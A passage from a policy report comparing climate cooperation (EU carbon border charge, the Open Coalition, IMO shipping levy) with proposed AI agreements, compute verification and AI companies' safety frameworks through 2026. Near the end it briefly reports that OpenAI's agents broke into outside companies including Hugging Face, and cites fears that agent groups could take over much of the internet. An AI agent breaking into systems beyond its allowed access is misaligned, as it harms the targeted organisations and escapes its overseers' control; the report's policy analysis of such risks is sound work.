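| Certificates the importer must buy | 635 − 100 | 535 |
| Cost at €82.32 each | 535 × €82.32 | €44,041 |

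That is about €44 per tonne of steel. Under current law, free allowances in these industries end in 2034. The importer would then need 1,900 certificates for the same shipment, costing €156,408 at the same price per certificate.

The Commission's rules on the deduction recognise carbon pricing in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other countries (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). But the importer can deduct only what the producer actually paid, after free allowances, refunds and other compensation. A mill that received all its allowances free has paid nothing, so its customers get no deduction. An independent certifier must confirm the payment unless the importer uses a default price set by the Commission. An importer without verified figures for the producer's emissions must use the Commission's default emission values,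 which include a mark-up, and can then deduct only the default price.

The foreign carbon price must also apply equally to goods sold at home and goods exported, so a government cannot keep the money by taxing only what its companies send to Europe.

### Whether the charge has spread carbon pricing

If the mill's own government charged it the full European price on these emissions, the importer would owe nothing and the revenue would stay in the mill's country. This gives other governments a reason to price carbon, and the reason is stronger the more their country exports to the EU. If a country sends a tenth of its steel to the EU, a lower EU charge would offset a higher domestic carbon price on that tenth, but other customers would pay more for the rest.

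Turkey provides the best evidence of an effect. It is the second-largest exporter to the EU, by tonnage, of the goods the charge covers (Oral, 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). Turkish officials had long cited the charge as a reason to price carbon, and in July 2025 parliament passed a climate law that provided for an emissions trading system. Brazil adopted its carbon market law in December 2024, India has been preparing a market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Some 80 carbon prices now cover about 28 per cent of world emissions.

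But many of these plans predate the charge. South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015. After years of regional trials, China's national market began trading in July 2021, the same month the Commission proposed the border charge. A government that already wants a carbon price can also use the EU charge as an excuse when dealing with its own industry. The charge probably hastened Turkey's scheme and influenced which industries other countries included, but the timing alone cannot show that it caused them to adopt carbon pricing.

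It has done less to raise carbon prices. *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026) notes that a low foreign carbon price qualifies for only a modest deduction. Chinese allowances, for example, have traded at a small fraction of the European price.

In the club models, each new member adds to the pressure on the countries still outside. The EU's border charge does not work this way, because a country can adopt a carbon price without charging for other countries' exports. Pressure would build if more countries added border charges of their own, as Britain plans to do in January 2027. The EU exempts goods from countries that join its carbon market, as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have, or link to it fully, as Switzerland has. Britain has opened negotiations on a link.

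### Concessions and protests

The EU made its largest concession before charging began. In 2025 it exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, not counting hydrogen and electricity. The Council of the EU expected this to exempt most small businesses and individuals. The Commission estimated that about 90 per cent of importers would be exempt, but that the rest accounted for about 99 per cent of the emissions. In August 2025 the EU also promised the United States that it would look for further flexibility. In its trade agreement with India, concluded in January 2026, the EU gave India no exemption but promised it any flexibility granted to others.

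Some countries let companies meet part of a carbon price obligation with credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. In another concession, the Commission's draft rules would count what companies paid for those credits towards the deduction. The draft would cap international credits at 10 per cent, according to Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*.

European industry has also pressed for relief. The Commission proposed changes to the carbon market in July 2026, and the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal published his own changes in September. Neder (2026) writes in *EU ETS amendments*, for the campaign group Sandbag, that both would increase free allowances and make the system less ambitious. The charge on imports is reduced to match the free allowances European factories receive, so increasing those allowances would also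 lower that charge.

Das (2026) reports in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* that small Indian manufacturers face extra costs and weaker European demand. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described growing worldwide opposition to the tax before COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya.

Russia has gone further and challenged the EU at the WTO. On 25 September 2026 the WTO set up a panel to hear the case, and Thailand and 17 others reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). Governments often reserve this right so they can follow a case that could affect them, so it does not mean that they all support Russia.

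The panel will consider whether the border charge discriminates between trading partners or against imports. Russia also challenges the free allowances. *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) explains that an industry qualifies for extra free allowances partly on the basis of how much it trades, including its exports. Russia argues that the allowances are therefore an export subsidy, which WTO rules prohibit. Even if the panel agrees with Russia, the dispute may remain unresolved, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

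### A proposal for a price floor

The Global Climate Policy Project's *Building a Climate Coalition* (June 2025), an interim report by experts convened by Harvard and MIT, proposed a club that would start with the industries the EU already covers. Members would price carbon from iron and steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser production. They would charge imports from non-members at the border, but not one another's goods, and would add countries and industries over time. Poorer members could also receive technology, finance and better access to markets.

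The group considered a single minimum price, for example $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and a graduated one. Under one graduated version, upper-middle-income members would charge two thirds of the rich members' price, and poorer members one third. The border charge on outsiders would match the rich members' price, whatever the outsider's income. At a price of $50, a cement exporter in a poor country would pay $50 per tonne to a foreign treasury if its government stayed out, and about $17 to its own treasury if its government joined. The group acknowledged that companies might move production from rich members to poor ones, which would be leakage within the coalition.

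The paper estimates that a broad coalition with a single price would cut emissions almost seven times as much as current policies, including the EU's border charge, and raise nearly $200 billion. But the estimate assumes that China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Canada, Australia and others have already joined the EU and Britain, so it doesn't show whether the border charge would be enough to bring those countries in.

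### The Open Coalition after its first year

Brazil took up the idea as host of the 2025 climate conference, COP30. Brazil, China, the EU and eight other countries endorsed a declaration on an Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets at the leaders' summit in Belém on 7 November. A compliance market is one that companies must take part in by law. The Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration* (2025) says the signatories produced about 40 per cent of world emissions, and credits the Harvard and MIT project with a catalytic role.

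Under the declaration, members would share experience of carbon pricing and "explore options to promote interoperability" of their markets in the long term. It did not include a price floor or a border charge. *Carbon Market Coalition Welcomes 18 Member Countries at COP30*, by Souto and Otero, lists the 18 endorsements the declaration had received by 15 November.

Fewer countries became full members. Brazil, China and the EU signed the coalition's terms of reference in Florence in May 2026, with Germany and New Zealand as the first to join them. Membership is for countries with a national compliance carbon market, or those setting one up. This is a looser test than it sounds, since Brazil chairs the coalition although its own market will not open until 2030, according to Eco-Business' *Can the Global South align the world’s carbon markets?*

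The website of the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets listed eleven members before COP31. Ten had endorsed the original declaration, and Turkey was new. The other eight endorsers, including Chile, Mexico, Rwanda and Zambia, were not on the list, though Monaco had become an observer. In September, members met in Wuhan, China, and adopted a work plan to 2030. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation that attended as an observer, urged them to bring in more developing countries (*WRI Calls For Greater Developing Country Participation in Global Carbon Market Coalition*, 2026).

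Indonesia and South Korea joined during COP31, bringing the coalition to 13 members and 34 observers, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (张 and 王, 2026, *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*). Ministers adopted a declaration on 16 November and divided the secretariat's work for its first two years. China leads on technical guidance, Brazil on administration and the EU on external relations. Working groups will cover market design, emissions measurement and verification, and carbon credits.

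Unlike the Climate Club, the coalition has brought China and the EU into the same group on carbon pricing, and it kept working when the wider conference in Antalya failed. But it requires very little of its members. If they come to trust one another's measurements, the EU could more easily accept their carbon prices at its border, and members might later agree on a price floor, though they have not yet agreed to negotiate one.

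### The shipping levy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, tried to set a carbon price for the whole industry at once. Owners can register their ships in any country that will accept them, so if a rule covered only ships under some flags, owners would switch to others. IMO rules largely avoid this problem because ports that apply them can enforce them on every visiting ship, whatever its flag.

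In April 2025 members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It set two limits on emissions from a ship's fuel, both of which would tighten each year. A ship that met the looser limit but missed the stricter one would pay $100 for each tonne of excess emissions, and one that missed both would pay $380 for each tonne above the looser limit. Much of the money would go to a fund to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping.

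Formal adoption in October 2025 required a two-thirds majority of the eligible countries voting. Before the meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. China, which had supported the draft in April, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus abstained, breaking with the rest of the EU.

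It is hard to say how many votes the American threats changed, since others, such as Greek shipowners, had their own objections. Climate clubs are usually designed so that members penalize outsiders, but here the largest outsider threatened supporters with penalties before the rule existed. This made supporting the rule riskier, especially for small countries that depend on American trade or visas.

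In September, Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that the framework had survived the next round of talks largely intact. When members met again in London in December, most still supported its core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia still opposed any mandatory price. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme, with liquefied natural gas among the eligible fuels.

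The session that was due to adopt the framework never reconvened. Instead, members agreed on 4 December on an outline for a new, weaker text. The outline starts with a single limit, which would split into two at an unspecified date, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Shipowners that missed the limit could invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that negotiators will work on the new text in April 2027 and that the IMO's secretary-general has said they will not return to the old framework.

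The IMO's secretary-general defended the decision not to vote, saying that a divided membership would make it harder to agree on the detailed guidelines. Many bodies in Hovi and Sprinz's data also prefer consensus even though their rules allow voting. Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Countries that want a levy could also charge ships at their own ports, as the EU has done since 2024, although the United States could threaten those countries too.

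### The Santa Marta conference

At COP30 more than eighty governments called for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, but oil-producing states kept it out of the final decision, which needed consensus. Colombia and the Netherlands then invited willing governments to a separate conference, which met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026.

Nearly sixty governments took part in the conference, including some oil and coal producers, but the United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia did not. The hosts had not planned to negotiate a treaty, and the conference set no common date for ending production. Participants agreed to keep working on national plans for leaving fossil fuels, and Tuvalu and Ireland offered to host a second conference.

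An agreement to limit production would face its own form of leakage. If Colombia stopped exporting coal, the world price would rise and other exporters would sell more, unless buyers also cut their demand. This is a reason to include importing countries such as the Netherlands. Colombia had stopped issuing new licences for oil and gas exploration under President Gustavo Petro, whose term ended in August 2026. Nothing Colombia accepted in Santa Marta prevents a later government from issuing them again.

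## First AI agreements and proposals for wider ones, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, governments signed several declarations on frontier AI and one binding treaty. By late October 2026, the treaty had one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Researchers also drafted more demanding agreements, which differ mainly in who would join first and what would make others follow.

### From Bletchley to Paris

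Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and keep meeting.

In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a second declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. China took part in the talks but signed neither text.

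By then, several governments had set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members have tested models together and compared methods, but the network has no authority over companies and does not include China. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name.

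The group split at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About sixty governments, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

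| Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | 20 countries and the EU | Signed, not ratified | Did not sign |
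| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 governments | Did not sign | Signed |

Each summit host negotiated a new text, so signing one did not commit a government to the next, and the summits did not build up a coalition. The signatories changed with the subject and with elections. Donald Trump, for example, had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit.

### The Council of Europe convention

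The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure AI systems are used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties within two years of joining.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members (Council of Europe, 2024). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from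 members. No EU country has signed separately, which leaves fifteen members that could supply them, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

This threshold is lower than those of Kyoto and Montreal, and no single country can block it. The signatories have therefore delayed because they feel little urgency. The EU plans to meet its obligations towards companies through its 2024 AI Act, so ratifying required few changes.

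The convention would place few limits on frontier developers. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion could cover much of what worries safety researchers, such as training a dangerous model or using it inside a company.

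For other private activity, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a blanket exemption. It also warns that unclear rules could undermine the convention's aim because private companies develop so much AI.

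The convention would also be hard to widen or strengthen. Countries that did not help negotiate it can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting them. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, as under the American Articles of Confederation. The convention has no procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets parties tighten its limits by vote. A party can leave on about three months' notice, compared with a year under the Kyoto Protocol.

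### Four ways to begin

The proposals for a stronger agreement start with different groups.

| Proposal | Who would begin | How it would widen | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Any group willing to adopt common standards | Each country joins by meeting the standards | Loss of markets and chips |
| Framework convention with protocols | A core group for the urgent protocol | Other countries ratify until membership is universal | Depends on the protocol |
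| Halt on superintelligence | United States and China | Access to chips, then pressure | Loss of chips, sanctions, possibly disruption of AI projects |
| Joint venture | United States and close partners | New members buy shares | No vote and no share of the profits |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on aviation, where an international organisation audits how well each state supervises its airlines. The new organisation would set minimum safety standards and certify countries. The standards could require licences for large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would oversee and inspect companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to open them to foreign officials. A country without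 the necessary staff could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

Certified countries would refuse imports of AI products from uncertified ones and stop exporting specialised chips to them. A stronger version would require countries to write these restrictions into their own laws to keep their certificates. This addresses a weakness of the climate clubs, whose members might not want to bear the cost of punishing an outsider. The restrictions would apply automatically, so a government that wanted to exempt a friendly country would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could drop the restrictions or leave too.

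One proposal is to hold talks among a small group of states alongside wider negotiations. If the wider talks fail, the small group can go ahead, and that prospect may make reluctant states more willing to agree.

Countries would still have to agree on a minimum standard, and their existing laws give them little to start from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these laws cover much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they regulate by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. Certification could allow for different laws that achieve the same result, but countries would first have to agree on which models to cover.

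In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues at a Canadian research institute proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which would combine a broad convention with narrower protocols. A core group could negotiate a protocol on the most urgent dangers before all countries had settled other questions, such as how to share AI's benefits. The protocol would be meant to become universal. Governments used the same form for the ozone layer and the climate, with very different results, so the form alone is a poor guide to whether the core group would grow. That would depend on what the protocol offered countries that joined.

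### Starting with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, works on the danger that AI could escape human control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

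The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations), a limit slightly below what some near-frontier models had needed by 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training methods.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The council would decide by consensus, giving each founder a veto. Other countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to the chips and the equipment to make them. If export controls failed, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other action to disrupt a dangerous project, a step no climate club has proposed.

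Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years, so the two founders would have about that long to bring in or restrain everyone else. Their combined power over chips, trade and security makes this plausible, but only if both want the agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither did in 2025.

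Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, poses a separate problem because China does not accept it as a state. The draft suggests following the example of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan also followed the Montreal Protocol's timetable without being a party to it.

### A joint venture with weighted shares

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed a different model in 2025. Countries would develop advanced AI together in a joint venture like Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Members would own shares, vote according to the size of those shares and divide the proceeds.

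Eleven countries signed Intelsat's first agreements in August 1964. The American shareholder, the company Comsat, began with a 61 per cent share. On important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block a decision but needed partners holding at least 12.5 per cent to pass one.

Newcomers could together take up to 17 per cent, and existing shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could fall from 61 per cent to no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). By 1973 Intelsat had more than eighty members, and the United States accepted less control under a permanent agreement that took effect that year. The agreement based shares on each member's use of the network and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

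Weighted voting may make it easier for a powerful state to start a coalition, since it does not have to accept equality with small states. Smaller members get an income and some influence over a technology they could not build alone. But a satellite network needs ground stations abroad and becomes more useful with each country it connects, while an American AI company can sell abroad without giving foreign governments a vote. The United States does depend on a few countries for chips and the machines that make them, so those countries have the best chance of getting a vote.

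The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much harm, but two rival AI projects could end up racing each other, which a safety agreement is supposed to prevent.

### Building trust before setting limits

Rivals are unlikely to accept limits or intrusive inspections at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full treaty.

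Arms control in Europe developed this way. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. In 1990, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft, with inspections to check the numbers.

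An AI agreement could begin with governments publishing their safety rules and the number of large data centres on their territory. They could then warn one another before very large training runs, report serious accidents and set up a hotline. Later they could exchange registers of chips and let inspectors check these against the chips they found. Limits would come last, once each side could tell whether the other was complying.

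Each step provides information needed for the next. An inspector who finds 5,000 chips in a building learns much more if the government has already declared how many should be there. A government also loses little by abandoning the early steps, so it can try them without trusting its rival much.

But the European sequence took fifteen years, and much of the progress followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Talks can also stop early. The parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on a system of inspections. The last step can also be reversed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on conventional forces in 2007 and left it in 2023.

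### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make these chips or the machines used to make them. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and track them to their buyers. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries would have 120 days to move all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

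Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could read training code on site and compare the computing time a developer declared with the time its chips had been running. Devices built into chips might eventually do some of this checking, but they are not ready, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

The number of chips outside supervision matters because a patient violator can make up for a small cluster by training for longer. The middle column of the table shows how long a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take on H100s at their full theoretical speed. Real runs might take twice as long. Training methods have also improved, so each year it takes about a third as much computing as the year before to reach a given level of ability. The last column shows how long the same result would take after three more years at that rate, when it would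 need 1/27 of the computing.

| H100 chips | Time today | Time after three years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 27 days |
| 100 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 hours |

A limit that is safe when countries sign would thus become too loose within a few years unless they lowered it or slowed research, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers can still pass on ideas in conversation, and a government that monitors scientists for a treaty could also use the same powers against dissidents.

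Another gap is that nobody has a complete list of the chips bought before an agreement. Governments would also have to keep inspectors from stealing commercial or military secrets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that automated monitoring could expose fewer secrets than human inspectors would, but warns that negotiating verification is always difficult and often fails.

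Controls on training also do little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues write that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to supervise its use as well, which would be more intrusive. This concern was no longer remote by mid-2026, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside companies.

### An AI version of Paris

Some writers want an AI agreement modeled on the Paris climate agreement, in which each country would write its own safety plan, report on it and strengthen it every few years. Such an agreement could include the United States and China from the beginning, because neither would have to accept a limit chosen by the other. Ho and colleagues place this kind of self-reporting at the least intrusive end of the range.

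Hale's idea of catalytic cooperation gives the best reason to expect more from voluntary plans. A good test for dangerous AI abilities costs money to develop but little to copy, so the first countries to act make it cheaper for others to follow. Safer products may also sell better. For these parts of AI safety, such plans might spread much as solar panels did.

By contrast, a country that holds back a powerful model may give its rivals an advantage, and its example does not reduce what they would lose by holding back too. A high average level of care would also help little if the danger comes from the least careful developer.

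Reviewers would also have trouble comparing the plans. Climate pledges are hard to compare even though governments can convert most of them into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and AI safety has no equivalent unit. If one government promised outside tests and another a larger safety institute, reviewers could not calculate which had promised more. A yearly timetable might keep up with the technology better than the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle, but many governments already file their climate plans late.

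### An AI version of Montreal

Others prefer the Montreal Protocol as a model because it made staying out costly. Its success also depended on a product that governments could define and ban, a substitute that did the same job, and a fund that helped poorer countries switch. AI has only partial equivalents of these.

The banned product could be a training run above a certain size, or a model that has not passed required tests. A limit on size would need regular revision, because a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produces a more capable model each year as methods improve, whereas a tonne of a given CFC always does the same damage. Tests measure what a model can do more directly, but a developer has to train the model before anyone can test it, which is too late for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models from existing.

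Chips are easier to control at a border, and the states in the supply chain could deny them to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol banned CFC exports to non-parties. The threat is strongest against a country that cannot make its own chips. China is investing heavily to make its own, and the longer it is denied them, the more reason it has to do so.

A ban on imports would be harder to enforce, as the Montreal Protocol's parties found with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Trager and colleagues propose to exclude goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, but inspectors could not tell by looking at a car whether it was designed with an unapproved model. Online AI services do not pass through customs, although governments could forbid companies to buy them and payment firms to handle the sales. A ban therefore seems workable for named services sold to large companies,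 but not for everything made with AI.

Whether a substitute exists depends on what the treaty forbids. Under a certification system, the substitute for an untested model is a tested one that does the same work at a slightly higher price. Developers that already test carefully could gain from such a rule, as American chemical companies did when the Montreal Protocol closed markets to their competitors' products. Under a halt, the substitutes would be existing models and specialised systems for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. These might satisfy most customers, but not a company or government that wants superintelligence to get ahead of its rivals, whereas refrigerator owners had no comparable reason to prefer CFCs.

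The nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund would be help with regulation and access to computing power and advanced models. Ho and colleagues suggest an international body that would develop or acquire AI systems and offer them to countries that accept safety rules. A poorer country could gain far more from this than it would lose by giving up frontier training it could not afford anyway. But a powerful model can help its new owner do harm, unlike the safer chemicals the fund paid for. The body would therefore have to keep control of its most dangerous systems, which would make the offer less attractive.

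A fund would also fail to sway the countries whose restraint matters most. In 1987 China and India were poor and had small CFC industries, so money could change their plans. The United States and China now have the leading AI developers, and payments are unlikely to outweigh the military and economic advantage each hopes to gain. To accept limits, they would need to believe that the danger to themselves outweighed the benefits of going ahead, as the United States did about ozone. But governments haven't agreed on an estimate of the costs and benefits of restraint in AI, and experts disagree widely about the danger.

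The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better guide to AI certification than to a halt in development. It is also more useful for bringing in the many countries that buy AI than for bringing in the two that lead in developing it.

### When a club makes widening harder

Ho and colleagues warn that clubs of like-minded countries, though they make decisions more easily, may find it harder to enlist others later. Outsiders may object to rules they had no part in writing, as Norwegian voters did over the European Community's fishing policy. They may also see the club as a way to hold them back. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict exports of advanced chips or chipmaking machines to China, with no provision for China to regain access by accepting safety rules. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a later safety club with the same members had the same purpose.

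The founders could reduce this risk by publishing the conditions for joining before imposing any penalty, and admitting every country that met them. They could also consult likely members on the text, although this would give up some of the speed that makes a small group attractive. The case for a club is strongest for urgent risks, which Ho and colleagues think a smaller group may have to address first.

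Admitting a rival early also has a drawback. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian technology with military uses, including some chips and chipmaking equipment. It replaced a Cold War group that had kept such technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia was one of the founders. The arrangement has since grown to 42 member states, but China is not one of them. The members keep common lists of controlled goods, which each applies through its own laws. They tell one another when they refuse certain exports, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to do the same.

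Changes to the lists need consensus. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many of the updates that other members wanted, without leaving or breaking any rule. Meanwhile, quantum computers and new generations of chips have been making the old lists out of date.

Other Wassenaar members responded by acting without Russia. Britain, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and others added similar controls on quantum and chip technology to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States did the same and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. The EU updated its common list in 2025 with items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt. These governments now form a smaller coalition inside the old one, based on matching national laws and easier trade among themselves. It can update its controls without Russia's consent, but it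 has no treaty and no common procedure for admitting members, and it excludes the countries it is trying to restrain.

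## AI companies try to bind one another, 2023 to 2026

While governments negotiated, AI companies made their own promises. A company can adopt a safety rule in weeks, without asking a legislature, and can drop it just as quickly. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and eight more made similar promises that September. By December 2026 outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and six companies had agreed to hire auditors, but all of these arrangements were still voluntary.

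### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and two Chinese developers.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do as a model approached that level of risk. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. The frameworks followed the example of the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic had adopted in September 2023.

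METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, keeps a list of the published policies. In February 2025 it listed eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which had published only a draft. METR later counted twelve, none of them Chinese. Signatories missing from the list faced no penalty. Their absence mattered less because most of the leading American developers had at least published something. But each company chose its own thresholds, as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement, so a company with lenient thresholds could keep its promise without changing much.

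### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the frameworks also let a company relax its rules if competitors did not follow similar ones. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It could relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment, and it had to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

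A company has good reason to want such a clause, because it would otherwise lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone much safer. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them. Each company also judges for itself what its rivals have done, usually from poor information.

No developer seems to have announced using such a clause. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going.

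In June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, reversed the condition, saying that Anthropic would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so. This would also leave the decision with the competitors, but it gave them a reason to be careful. It required a way to verify what each of them was doing.

### From the July letter to Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask their employers to slow down. A copy of the signatures from that day lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the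 letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter did not commit the companies to anything, so they risked little by endorsing it.

Six weeks later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

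Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to study. He thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps, each with more participants than the last:

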